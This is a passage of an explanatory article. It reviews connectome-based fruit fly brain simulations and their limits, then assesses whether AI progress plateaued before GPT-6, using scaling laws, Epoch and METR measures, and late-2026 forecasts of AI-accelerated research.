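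The sign is +1 if *j* excites other cells and −1 if it inhibits them. The team took these signs from earlier predictions of the chemical each neuron releases. An inhibitory neuron with 20 synapses onto a target therefore has a weight of −20*W*. *W* is the same throughout the brain and was the only number the team fitted. They chose it so that when the fly's sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second, a motor neuron that helps extend the feeding tube fired at about 80% of its maximum rate.

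The team then stimulated other sensory neurons in the model and observed which cells responded. The model reproduced the known pathways by which sugar and water trigger feeding, bitter tastes suppress it, and touching the antennae makes a fly groom them. The team also compared the model's predictions with recordings from real flies, and with what flies did when particular neurons were switched on or off. Zanichelli and colleagues, who include Shiu, report that 91% of 164 predictions were correct. One of them, that a little-understood group of taste neurons inhibits feeding, was new.

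The model has no body, so "feeding" means activity in the right motor neurons. Its neurons are silent until someone stimulates them, unlike those in a living brain. It leaves out direct electrical connections between cells and treats dopamine as a simple excitatory signal. Shiu and colleagues tested mainly circuits that biologists already understood well, so the 91% may not hold for courtship or navigation.

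Other fly models support the idea that wiring reveals function. Janne Lappalainen and colleagues modelled about 45,000 neurons in the fly's visual system, based their connections on the connectome, and trained the model's remaining settings to detect motion. The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0* reports that the model accurately predicts which neurons in living flies respond to different sights. It did much worse when the team altered its wiring or swapped excitation and inhibition. The Kempner Institute's *Searching for Links Between Brain and Behavior in the Fruit Fly* describes a model of grooming that identified ten types of neuron likely to coordinate the behaviour. When researchers activated one inhibitory type in real flies, the flies stopped grooming almost immediately, as the model had predicted.

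### Eon's fly and the game-playing flies

In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems, where Shiu heads engineering, announced that it had "uploaded" a fly. Its video showed a simulated fly moving around a virtual world. According to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Eon had combined a fly connectome, a model of part of the visual system, and a simulated body called NeuroMechFly, all of them already published. It connected them using reinforcement learning, training networks to imitate a walking fly.

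Eon has not published how the connection works, which makes its claim hard to assess. Srinivas Turaga, who also models fly brains, told The Transmitter that any random network connected to the body this way might make it walk. Shiu accepted that the result is "not a full blown copy of a fly" and suggested calling it a digital twin or an embodied model. Eon's description, which Human Progress quotes, gives the accuracy of Shiu's earlier model as 95%, not 91%.

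In September 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced that Google, the Janelia research campus and others had published MaleCNS, a complete map of a male fly's central nervous system and the largest brain map so far. It has about 166,700 neurons, according to *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (Popular AI, 2026). Unlike the map Shiu used, it includes the nerve cord, which carries signals between the brain and the body much as a spinal cord does. Modellers can now follow a signal from the eyes to the neurons that move the legs.

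Within days, hobbyists had connected the map to video games. Gizmodo's *Google Mapped a Fruit Fly's Brain* (2026) describes a project in which each frame of the shooting game Doom stimulates sensory neurons, and a program translates the resulting activity into game controls. When the player takes damage, the program stimulates two dopamine cells. Another project connects the map to a Super Mario game, in which Mario repeatedly bumps into walls.

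Mineault examined the demonstrations with available code and concluded that most don't show a full loop from sensation to movement. The creator of a fly that plays Beat Saber, a game about hitting blocks in time to music, said it had been overtrained on one song and couldn't play others. The fly made little use of what it saw. In other projects, programmers trained a flexible artificial network on top of the connectome, or used backpropagation to adjust the connectome itself. In either case, the training could account for the behaviour, whatever the fly's wiring contributed.

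The demonstrations do show that simulating a fly brain takes little computing. *Fly Rig Anatomy* (2026) describes a hobbyist's simulation of all 166,700 neurons with Shiu's settings. A home graphics card simulates 20 milliseconds of neural activity in about 14 milliseconds. The simulated fly sees through a webcam and drives a small walking machine, whose motion sensors feed the fly's sense of balance. The Doom and Mario projects have no such feedback from a body.

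### A worm's nervous system in a fly's body

Two weeks after Eon's announcement, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, showed how misleading this kind of demonstration can be. They attached the connectome of a worm to the body of a fly. The model repeats the following loop:

1. The simulated fly body has 148 sensors, which report the angles of its legs and body and how fast those angles are changing.
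2. A fixed, random mixture of these signals goes to the worm's 82 sensory neurons, whether a given neuron normally detects touch, chemicals or something else.
3. Activity spreads through the worm's 302 neurons. The strength of each connection depends on its number of synapses, as in Shiu's model.
4. An artificial network compresses the activity of the worm's motor neurons into 16 numbers, then expands them into 42 commands for the fly's six legs.
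5. A physics simulator moves the body, and the sensors report the new angles.

Only the network in step 4 learns. Brunton and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning to reproduce the joint movements of real walking flies. It produced very realistic walking, with the right joint angles and coordination between the legs. But worms have no legs, and a fly has more leg motor neurons than a worm has neurons in its whole body.

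Their explanation is that the worm's connectome acts as a reservoir, a fixed network that turns its input into many varied signals. A trained network can then combine those signals into almost any output. Walking repeats the same cycle, so the trained network mainly needs information about where the legs are in that cycle. The sensors in step 1 supply this information, and the worm's neurons may do little more than pass it on. Brunton and colleagues expect randomly connected neurons to work just as well.

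Realistic behaviour is therefore poor evidence that a model works as the animal does, at least when a flexible trained network sits between the model brain and the body. The digital sphinx matches a fly's outputs for reasons unrelated to flies, so it simulates walking but doesn't emulate a fly. This hardly matters for usefulness, because the model would still suit someone who only wanted a machine that walks like a fly.

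The journal eLife published the work in August 2026 with comments from three reviewers. They supported the warning but thought the experiment too thin. The reviews of *The digital sphinx* raise these objections:

- Brunton and colleagues never tested their claim about random connections. They could have shuffled the worm's wiring, or replaced it with a random network or a simpler system.
- The wiring may not be irrelevant. Worms wriggle rhythmically and flies step rhythmically, so the trained network might be using a real rhythm-producing circuit. The worm's wiring might do worse at visual navigation, for example.
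- Imitating a short stretch of movement may be an easy task, in which case success would mean little even for a model built entirely from good data.
- The same doubts apply to published models that use reinforcement learning, and to other models with many adjustable parameters.
- Brunton and colleagues knew from the start that their model was nonsense. They didn't say how anyone could have discovered this from the results if the model had contained a fly's brain instead.

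The last objection matters most when assessing a claim like Eon's. One way to answer it is to make the same change to the model and the animal. If switching off a type of neuron affects both in the same way, the model has probably captured something about what that neuron does. The models of feeding and grooming passed tests like this. The digital sphinx could not be tested this way because its neurons have no counterparts in a fly.

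Benjamin Cowley and colleagues trained an artificial network to predict what male flies do during courtship. They filmed courting flies after silencing one of 23 types of visual neuron at a time, and switched off the matching unit in the network while it learned from that behaviour. The activity of the network's units later had a 35% correlation with recordings from the real neurons, although the network had learned only from behaviour.

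### Does the fly's own wiring help?

*Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) made the kind of comparison the reviewers wanted, using a different model. This model, FlyGM, uses the wiring of a fly's brain to control a simulated fly. The wiring stays fixed, while training adjusts the networks that bring signals in and out, a set of values for each neuron, and a rule that all the neurons share for updating their state. FlyGM first learned to imitate an ordinary artificial network that could already control the body, and then improved by reinforcement learning.

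Three other controllers were trained in the same way as FlyGM. One had the fly's wiring with the connections shuffled, so that each neuron kept its number of incoming and outgoing connections but had different partners. Another had completely random wiring. The third was an ordinary layered network with more adjustable parameters than FlyGM. FlyGM learned to imitate its teacher in fewer training steps than any of them, so the fly's wiring seems to make learning more efficient.

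It also steered better. The table gives the average error in the fly's direction, in degrees, after all the training.

| Controller | Slow, straight | Faster, straight | Moderate turn | Sharp turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly wiring with synapse counts and signs (FlyGM) | 5.0 | 5.6 | 6.4 | 8.3 |
| Fly wiring with all connections equal | 4.9 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 11.0 |
| Shuffled wiring with all connections equal | 7.8 | 7.8 | 9.7 | 13.6 |
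| Random wiring with all connections equal | 12.1 | 11.3 | 17.5 | 125.4 |
| Ordinary layered network | 6.8 | 7.2 | 8.9 | 13.9 |

Comparing the second and third rows is the fairest test of the wiring, because the shuffled network had no synapse counts or signs. The fly's wiring reduced the error by 37% on slow, straight walks but only 19% on sharp turns. When Jin and colleagues also removed the separate values for each neuron, the error on sharp turns rose to 13.2 degrees, hardly better than with shuffled wiring.

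The wiring helps, but FlyGM isn't an emulation. Each of its neurons holds 32 numbers that don't correspond to anything measured in a cell. The model also lacks the nerve cord, so a trained output network turns the brain's signals into leg movements, much as in the digital sphinx.

Shiu and colleagues treated neurons that release glutamate as inhibitory in their model, while Jin and colleagues treated them as excitatory in FlyGM. These assumptions can't both be right about the same connection, yet both models did well on their own tests. In FlyGM, training may be able to make up for connections with the wrong sign.

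FlyGM is modest evidence that a brain's wiring can be a good starting point for training an AI. But the task was to move a fly's body, which evolution shaped that wiring to do. No one has shown that the wiring would help with language or programming. The ordinary networks could also make the body walk, and FlyGM was trained using one of them.

### How much detail does a brain model need?

Shiu's model leaves out neurons' branches, ion channels and most of their chemistry, and makes every neuron identical, but it still predicts which cells respond to sugar and which of them matter for feeding. Very simple neurons with real wiring can therefore reproduce some of what a brain does, which gives some support to the view that intelligence doesn't depend on the fine detail of neurons.

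Researchers at the Blue Brain Project modelled 4.2 million neurons in a rat's cortex, with detailed branches and ion channels, and 14.2 billion synapses. They had no connectome, so they inferred the connections largely from where the branches of neighbouring cells came close together. The model reproduced activity seen in several experiments, but the neuroscientist Yves Frégnac objected that its wiring was realistic only in a statistical sense. Many different settings of such a model can also produce similar activity, so the detail in its cells couldn't make up for the missing data about how they connect.

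What works for a fly may not work for a mammal, whose cortex depends more on learning. Flies learn too. For example, a male remembers being rejected by females. But synapses never change in Shiu's model or in most others based on a connectome. Stimulating a simulated fly's dopamine cells when it takes damage in Doom therefore can't teach it anything unless the programmer adds a rule for changing synapses. A connectome doesn't supply that rule, because it shows only the wiring of a dead animal at one moment.

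Fixed synapses would seriously limit an emulation's general usefulness. The emulated person might keep old knowledge and skills but couldn't store new memories in the usual way. Like a released LLM, they would have to rely on notes.

Nobody knows which other details are necessary. Zanichelli and colleagues list neuropeptides, hormones, glia and electrical connections among the candidates. To settle the question, they want researchers to record activity, wiring and molecules from the same small animals, then test which measurements a model needs. Researchers have started with one young zebrafish, recording about 70,000 of its neurons for two hours. In 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues expected a map of the same fish's wiring within about a year.

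### Emulation as a route to general usefulness

Whole-brain emulation isn't a practical alternative to training artificial networks today. The best whole-brain models reproduce parts of a fly's behaviour, while LLMs already write software and prove theorems. Even a perfect emulation of a mouse, which may cost a billion dollars, couldn't do human work such as checking a contract. Emulation is still of interest because a faithful emulation of a skilled person would be generally useful almost by definition, and its builders wouldn't need a theory of intelligence.

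Emulation could catch up if mapping became thousands of times cheaper and researchers learned to infer how a neuron behaves from its structure and molecules, since nobody expects to record every neuron in a living human brain. Progress on both problems already depends on artificial networks, which trace neurons through microscope images and help fit models to recordings. Human brain emulation is therefore more likely to arrive after generally useful AI, and with its help, than to be the first example of it.

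## Whether progress would level off before GPT-6

Artificial networks are well ahead of brain emulation, but they could still stall before reaching general usefulness. In 2024 and 2025, many well-informed people thought the returns to training were already running out, and some expected a plateau before GPT-6.

A model's number is a poor yardstick, because OpenAI decides which model gets which name. The word "plateau" causes more trouble, because people use it for three different claims:

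- Each further drop in prediction error costs more than the last.
- Scores on benchmarks stop rising.
- Models stop becoming more useful.

The first can be true while the other two are false.

### What a scaling law predicts

The best-known scaling law comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), in which a DeepMind team fitted a formula to more than 400 training runs:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β*

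*L* is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next token, averaged over all the tokens. *N* is the number of parameters (weights and biases) and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. *E* is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because text is not perfectly predictable. The team's estimates were *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, *α* = 0.34 and *β* = 0.28.

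The team also trained a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives it a loss of

1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.94

With ten times as many parameters and ten times as many tokens, the loss is

1.69 + 0.038 + 0.086 = 1.81

Training takes about 6 × *N* × *D* operations, so the second model needs a hundred times as much computation. Another hundredfold increase would lower the loss only to 1.75. Each hundredfold increase roughly halves the part of the loss above *E*, so each reduction is about half the size of the one before. The probability the model typically assigns to the correct next token rises from 14% to 16% and then to 17%.

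The formula also explains a mistake in earlier models. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an influential law from 2020 was based on the early stages of training, so it favoured models that were too big for their data. GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter, while the 2022 formula suggests about 20. DeepMind's own Gopher had 280 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. The formula predicts a loss of 1.99 for Gopher, worse than Chinchilla's, although Gopher took nearly as much computation to train.

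In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI reconstructed the data from the DeepMind team's graphs and found that the published constants fitted it poorly. Their fit has a floor of 1.82, so the loss of 1.81 in the example above would be impossible. With their constants, the same hundredfold increase lowers the loss from 1.97 to 1.89. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula also extrapolates poorly from small training runs to large ones, and that its predictions get worse as the gap in size grows.

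The corrections matter for planning a training run, but with or without them, returns diminish and developers should enlarge the model and its data at nearly the same rate. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives that the ratio of tokens to parameters that makes the best use of computation is proportional to *C*^((*α* − *β*)/(*α* + *β*)), where *C* is the computation. A hundred times more computation raises this ratio by 56% with the original constants and lowers it by 11% with Besiroglu's.

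### From prediction error to ability

Loss is an average over all kinds of text, and most tokens are easy or unimportant. Suppose one token in a thousand depends on several steps of reasoning, and a better model raises the probability of getting those tokens right from 5% to 80%. That would be a large gain in ability, yet the average loss would fall by only 0.003. Suppose another model raises the probability of predicting routine phrases, which make up a tenth of the text, from 50% to 60%. Its loss would fall by 0.018, six times as much, without making the model noticeably more useful.

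A small improvement in accuracy at each step can also greatly raise the success rate on long tasks. If a job has 50 steps and an error at any step ruins it, a model that gets each step right 98% of the time finishes 36% of jobs. At 99.5% per step, it finishes 78%. Someone who delegates whole jobs sees the success rate double, even though tests of single steps show hardly any progress.

Diminishing returns in loss therefore don't imply diminishing returns in usefulness. They don't rule them out either, because a fall in loss may come from tokens that matter little to usefulness. Pre-training loss also doesn't measure what a model gains afterwards from reinforcement learning.

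### Why a plateau looked likely

One reason to expect progress to level off was the limited supply of data. In 2024 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that the public stock of human-written text, adjusted for quality, was about 300 trillion tokens, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected developers to use all of it between 2026 and 2032. At 20 tokens per parameter, 300 trillion tokens would be enough to train a model with 15 trillion parameters, which would take about 50 times as much computation as training Grok 4. But developers often use far more than 20 tokens per parameter, because a smaller model trained on more text is cheaper to run. The largest Qwen3 model was trained on about 150 tokens per parameter, and developers who use that ratio would run out of text sooner.

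Language models can train on the same text more than once. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) found that up to four passes over the data are almost as good as the same amount of new text, and that the benefit of further passes then fades. Repetition therefore postpones the data limit by a few years.

The second reason was disappointment with larger training runs. In November 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI's next big model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported similar trouble at Google and Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and had been one of the strongest believers in scale, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pre-training had plateaued. A month later he called data the fossil fuel of AI, because the internet contains a limited amount of it.

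OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It charged developers $75 per million input tokens, 30 times the price of GPT-4o, and withdrew the model from its developer service within five months. GPT-4.5 scored 137.6 on Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks. Ten weeks earlier, o1, a model trained to reason at length, had scored 142.7 with a smaller price increase over GPT-4o. Yet GPT-4.5 was the best model without such training, and slightly above the trend for such models. Bigger pre-training still improved models, but OpenAI had found that training them to reason was a cheaper way to do so.

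Expectations for GPT-5 were very high, and its reception in August 2025 spread the idea of a plateau more than any graph did. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the model "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming". Many users disliked it, and OpenAI restored access to GPT-4o within days.

Measurements also seemed to show progress slowing. METR, a research group that tests what AI systems can do, estimated that GPT-5 could complete software tasks that take a skilled person 2 hours 17 minutes about half the time. tdko, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that the previous record was 1 hour 50 minutes. At an 80% success rate, the task length had risen only from 20 minutes to 25. tdko took this as strong evidence against the very fast progress in *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems automate AI research within two years.

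Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* drew the milder conclusion that progress would be slower but wouldn't level off. It judged that GPT-5 probably didn't rest on a much better pre-trained model, which suggested that OpenAI saw weaker returns in pre-training than in reinforcement learning. Going from 25-minute tasks to month-long ones, about a 400-fold increase, takes between eight and nine doublings. If task lengths doubled every 170 days, models would do month-long tasks with 80% reliability in about four years.

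In a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published in March 2025, 76% of 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The question was about the eventual outcome, so someone could give that answer and still expect ten more years of rapid progress, although people often cite the result as a prediction of a plateau. The question also left "current approaches" undefined at a time when those approaches were changing.

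### Four kinds of sceptic

The best-known critics of scaling disagreed with each other about what was missing.

Marcus argued in 2022 that deep learning was "hitting a wall". He thinks that networks handle cases like those in their training data but fail unpredictably on others, and that they need explicit symbols and rules to reason reliably. He expected more data and larger models to reduce the errors without removing their cause.

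Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that systems which predict one token at a time are likely to go wrong in long answers. If each token has a chance *e* of introducing a permanent error, the chance that an answer of *n* tokens is still right is (1 − *e*)^*n*. With an error rate of 0.1%, that chance is 37% after 1,000 tokens and almost zero after 10,000. LeCun concluded that such systems are a dead end, and that AI should instead learn a model of the world, largely from video, and plan with it. His formula assumes that a model can't recover from a mistake. Models trained to reason do recover, by checking their work and starting again, and they often write more than 10,000 tokens before they answer.

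In a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Richard Sutton objected that LLMs learn to imitate what people say and have no goal in the world against which to check whether they are right. He expects systems that keep learning from their own experience to overtake them. His objection surprised people who had read his essay *The Bitter Lesson* as a defence of LLMs. On this view, LLMs are another way of building in human knowledge, so the essay's lesson counts against them.

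Sutskever, who by then ran his own company, told the same interviewer two months later that the field was moving from an age of scaling back to an age of research. His main complaint was that models generalise much worse than people do. He said they excel on tests but make elementary mistakes, such as fixing one bug by bringing back another. He still expected existing methods to keep improving for some time.

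*Thinking Beyond Tokens* (Qureshi, Sapkota and colleagues, 2025) made the more sweeping claim that scaling "yields diminishing returns and cannot achieve AGI" because the limits lie in the architecture, and that training after pre-training only refines behaviour within those limits. Of these positions, this one conflicts most directly with what followed, because much of the progress came from training after pre-training.

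### Where the gains came from

OpenAI introduced o1 in September 2024. It had used reinforcement learning to train the model to write a long chain of reasoning before answering, and the model's accuracy rose with the amount of computation used both in that training and for each answer. GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems in a mathematics competition for strong American school students, and o1 solved 74%.

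Using more computation on each answer helped further. When o1 made 64 attempts at every problem and gave its most common answer, it solved 83%. With 1,000 attempts and a second model to pick the best, it solved 93%. These returns diminish too, since 64 times the computation added nine percentage points. The approach works best where something can check the attempts. If a model solves a problem one time in ten, and a proof checker can recognise a correct solution, there is an 88% chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts will succeed.

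Synthetic data, which models write for other models to learn from, eased the shortage of text, but it can also make models worse. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed that models trained over and over on each other's output lose the rarer parts of the original data and eventually produce nonsense. In their main experiments each generation's output replaced the human text, and Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that the problem largely goes away if developers keep the human text and add synthetic data to it. Developers can also discard bad examples, which is easiest with programs and proofs. Alibaba used earlier Qwen models to write some of the mathematics and code on which it trained Qwen3.

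Agents used these abilities to produce finished work. An agent is a model whose harness lets it act repeatedly, for example by editing files, running a program, reading the error message and trying again. In February 2026 Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, was earning revenue at a rate of more than $2.5 billion a year. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that coding agents had "exploded in usefulness and popularity". With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced a harness that keeps notes when the model's input window fills up and lets the model search its earlier windows.

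Pre-training didn't stop either. In March 2025, Todd predicted that four drivers of progress would keep working through 2028: pre-training, reinforcement learning, computation at the time of use, and the software around agents. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that all four were still working in October 2026. Todd's numerical forecasts, like those of most experts and superforecasters, had been too low.

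OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, eight weeks after GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra did far better than Sol on several tests, though their scores on one composite index were almost the same (61.2 against 60.9). GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November, when the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it second on its general index. When releases are this close together, comparing a model only with its predecessor can hide steady progress.

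### Two measures that span the generations

A benchmark stops being informative once models score close to 100%. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that leading benchmarks often reach this point within two years. To follow progress for longer, researchers need a measure that remains useful after individual tests stop being informative.

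Epoch AI's index estimates every model's ability and every benchmark's difficulty together. A model's expected score on a benchmark depends on the gap between its ability and the benchmark's difficulty, so results on hard tests can separate models that all get perfect scores on easy ones. Epoch sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150.

METR's measure uses human time instead. METR records how long skilled people take over a range of software tasks, then has a model attempt them. It fits a curve of roughly this form:

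chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's time horizon, and *k* sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the model has a 50% chance of success. GPT-5's time horizon is 137 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%, which gives a *k* of about 0.8. The formula then gives GPT-5 a 26% chance on a task that takes a person eight hours, so the horizon isn't a hard limit.

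| Model | Release | Epoch's index | METR's time horizon (50% success) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | About 5 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | About 40 minutes |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 137.6 | Not shown |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 1 hour 32 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155.0 | About 14.5 hours at first estimate |
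| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | Not shown |

On Epoch's index, the best models without reasoning training gained 6 points a year, while the best models since o1 have gained 14. GPT-5 scored 24 points above GPT-4 and falls almost exactly on the later trend line, which gives 150.1 for its release date. People who called it a disappointment were comparing it with o3, which had been released less than four months earlier.

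The series ends in August 2026, before GPT-6 Astra. At that point Claude Fable 5 still held the record it had set on 9 June. The trend line had reached about 164, but the gap between the record and the trend line was within Epoch's margin for the next record-setting model. Two months without a new record is too short a period to count as a plateau.

METR's series rose faster still. METR (2026) revised its tasks in January and re-estimated 14 models, and most of the new estimates fell within the old margins of error. By April, Kokotajlo and colleagues put the doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months. *METR Time Horizons* describes growth of about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. Commenters there noticed that the 80% horizon had grown more slowly than the 50% horizon, though the two had previously moved together. They suspected that noise had inflated some recent estimates.

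The measurements are noisy. METR's 95% range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 6 to 98 hours, because the model could already do nearly all of the tasks. Adding longer tasks is slow, since timing two people on each of 50 tasks that last 32 hours would take 3,200 hours of expert work. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues wrote in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

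Each measure partly makes up for a weakness in the other. A point on Epoch's index has no fixed meaning in terms of work, so a straight line on it doesn't prove that usefulness rises steadily. METR's unit, an hour of human work, is meaningful, but METR counts only software work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that people read the graph as a forecast for knowledge workers in general.

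### Which plateau happened?

The first plateau claim was right, and had been since long before 2024. Each further drop in prediction error takes more compute, as the scaling law predicts. This doesn't indicate a sudden change, because under a power law each doubling of compute reduces the error by the same percentage.

The claim that benchmark scores would level off before GPT-6 was wrong. Scores on individual tests stopped rising because models already answered nearly all the questions correctly. Scores on harder tests kept rising, and Epoch's index rose faster after the supposed plateau than before it. tdko was correct that 2025 would bring no model with eight times GPT-5's horizon, but that counts against one very fast forecast and doesn't show that progress stopped.

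Usefulness also kept rising, though the evidence is less direct. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd uses the revenue of leading AI companies as a sign of what customers think the models are worth. Excluding Google's Gemini, that revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. This acceleration would be hard to explain if the models had stopped getting better at paid work, although companies can buy products that disappoint them and a few large customers can account for much of the growth.

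The gains were uneven. Epoch AI found in April 2026 that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. It found no clear speed-up on WeirdML, which tests models on unusual machine-learning problems without outside tools, but it had only about a year of earlier results for that test and could have missed a change. This evidence is compatible with slower progress on work that is hard to check, which would matter a great deal to general usefulness.

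### Was scaling enough after all?

Whether these events refute the sceptics depends on what "scaling" means. If it means making the network larger and training it on more human text, the sceptics were largely right that this would not be enough. GPT-4.5 came closest to testing this, and a model trained to reason beat it at a lower price. Developers responded by changing their methods, which suggests that the old approach was yielding smaller gains.

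Scaling continued, if it means using more computation on networks of simple units, with general methods that can benefit from it. Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning both produce better results as developers use more computation for them. Neither changed the networks' basic design, and developers got past GPT-4.5 without needing to add dendrites or a connectome.

Some of the critics' arguments have held up better than others. Models now write programs and call proof checkers, so Marcus can point out that they rely on symbols. But the networks learned to use these tools, and no one built rules for reasoning into them, which was his central proposal. LeCun's argument about compounding errors has held up poorly, because it implies that long tasks should stay out of reach, and models have moved from tasks that take minutes to tasks that take hours. This progress doesn't address his doubts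 about physical skills. Sutton can fairly say that much of the progress came from reinforcement learning, which is learning from experience. But this learning mostly stops when today's models are released, and he wants it to continue for the whole life of the system.

Sutskever's position is the hardest to test, because he expected both continued improvement and an eventual need for something new. Much the same is true of the AAAI respondents. Progress in 2025 and 2026 refutes the narrower prediction that the field would stall while it looked for the missing ideas. The ideas that sustained progress were fairly simple, and several labs had them within months of each other.

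### The forecasts of November 2026

By late 2026 the debate had moved from whether progress would stop to whether AI was speeding up its own development. METR sent staff to Anthropic for eleven weeks to study how much AI was accelerating the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% range from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

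Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence could be interpreted in several ways.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, changed its forecasts within a week. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) converted METR's estimate into a 1.7-fold speed-up caused by AI. Three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by November was less than 4% even under their most aggressive model. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. By this they mean an AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than have the world's best human team without AI. They also give a 35–65%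 chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

The forecasters tried several methods. Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line gave a date in the second half of 2027, and extending what Anthropic's staff say about their own productivity gave mid-2028. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of the methods use METR's report, which influenced the forecast more than any other evidence. The group has also predicted overly fast progress before. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to 75%.

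Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, forecasts a less demanding milestone that he calls "minimal AGI", a system that can do the kinds of mental work people typically can, without matching the best of them. Digg reported on 25 November 2026 that Legg put the chance of reaching this before 2028 at over 50%, provisionally 65%. He had given roughly even odds for 2028 for more than a decade, so this is a modest change to a forecast that predates LLMs. Demis Hassabis, another co-founder, expects AGI within two to three years, according to *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026).

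Surveys of researchers give much later dates. Sarma and colleagues cite one with a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task. Researchers answered it in 2023, before models learned to reason at length, and the median had already moved 13 years earlier in a single year. The people who forecast the earliest dates either run AI companies or have studied rapid progress for years, so they have better information but also a reason to believe that progress will be rapid.

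### How progress could still level off

Progress that continued until GPT-6 can still slow down later. Ramez Naam, a technologist and science-fiction writer, makes the fullest recent case for such a slowdown in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). Naam expects very fast progress by the standards of other technologies, but argues that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources and that good ideas get harder to find. Naam estimates that the process in which AI improves AI would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself without growing resources.

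Naam wrote in September, before METR's report. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Both findings can be true, because research at Anthropic sped up while its computing power was also growing quickly, and METR's estimate doesn't show what would happen if that growth stopped.

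Progress will probably slow at some point. The cost of a training run can grow from $1 billion to $10 billion, and perhaps to $100 billion, but another tenfold increase would bring it to $1 trillion. Redwood Research expected growth in computing power to start slowing around 2029, and Lifland and Kokotajlo also expect it to slow, along with growth in the number of researchers. If AI hasn't taken over most of the research by then, progress would depend more on better methods than on larger budgets.

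Reinforcement learning faces a version of this limit sooner. If it uses 1% of the computation that goes into a model, developers can give it a hundred times more while only doubling the total, and the results look impressive. Once it uses half, its computation can grow only as fast as the whole budget. *METR Time Horizons* includes the argument that the recent tenfold yearly growth depends on reinforcement learning catching up in this way, and will slow once it has caught up.

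The last argument is that feedback is slow or hard to score in many valuable jobs, such as management. Skill in programming and mathematics may carry over to such work, as it already has to some extent. If it carries over poorly, Epoch's index could keep rising while usefulness levelled off in management, teaching and much physical work.

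## How close GPT-6-class systems come to human-level usefulness

Trend lines show how fast AI is improving, but not how much of a person's work it can do now. For GPT-6 Astra, the most discussed evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games that people can solve but earlier models could barely solve.

### Games without instructions

In an ARC-AGI-3 game, the player sees a grid and has a few possible actions, but nobody explains the controls, the rules or the goal. ARC Prize says this tests the ability to explore, build a model that predicts what will happen, work out what counts as success, and plan how to achieve it. Human testers solved every game between them, though no one person necessarily solved them all.

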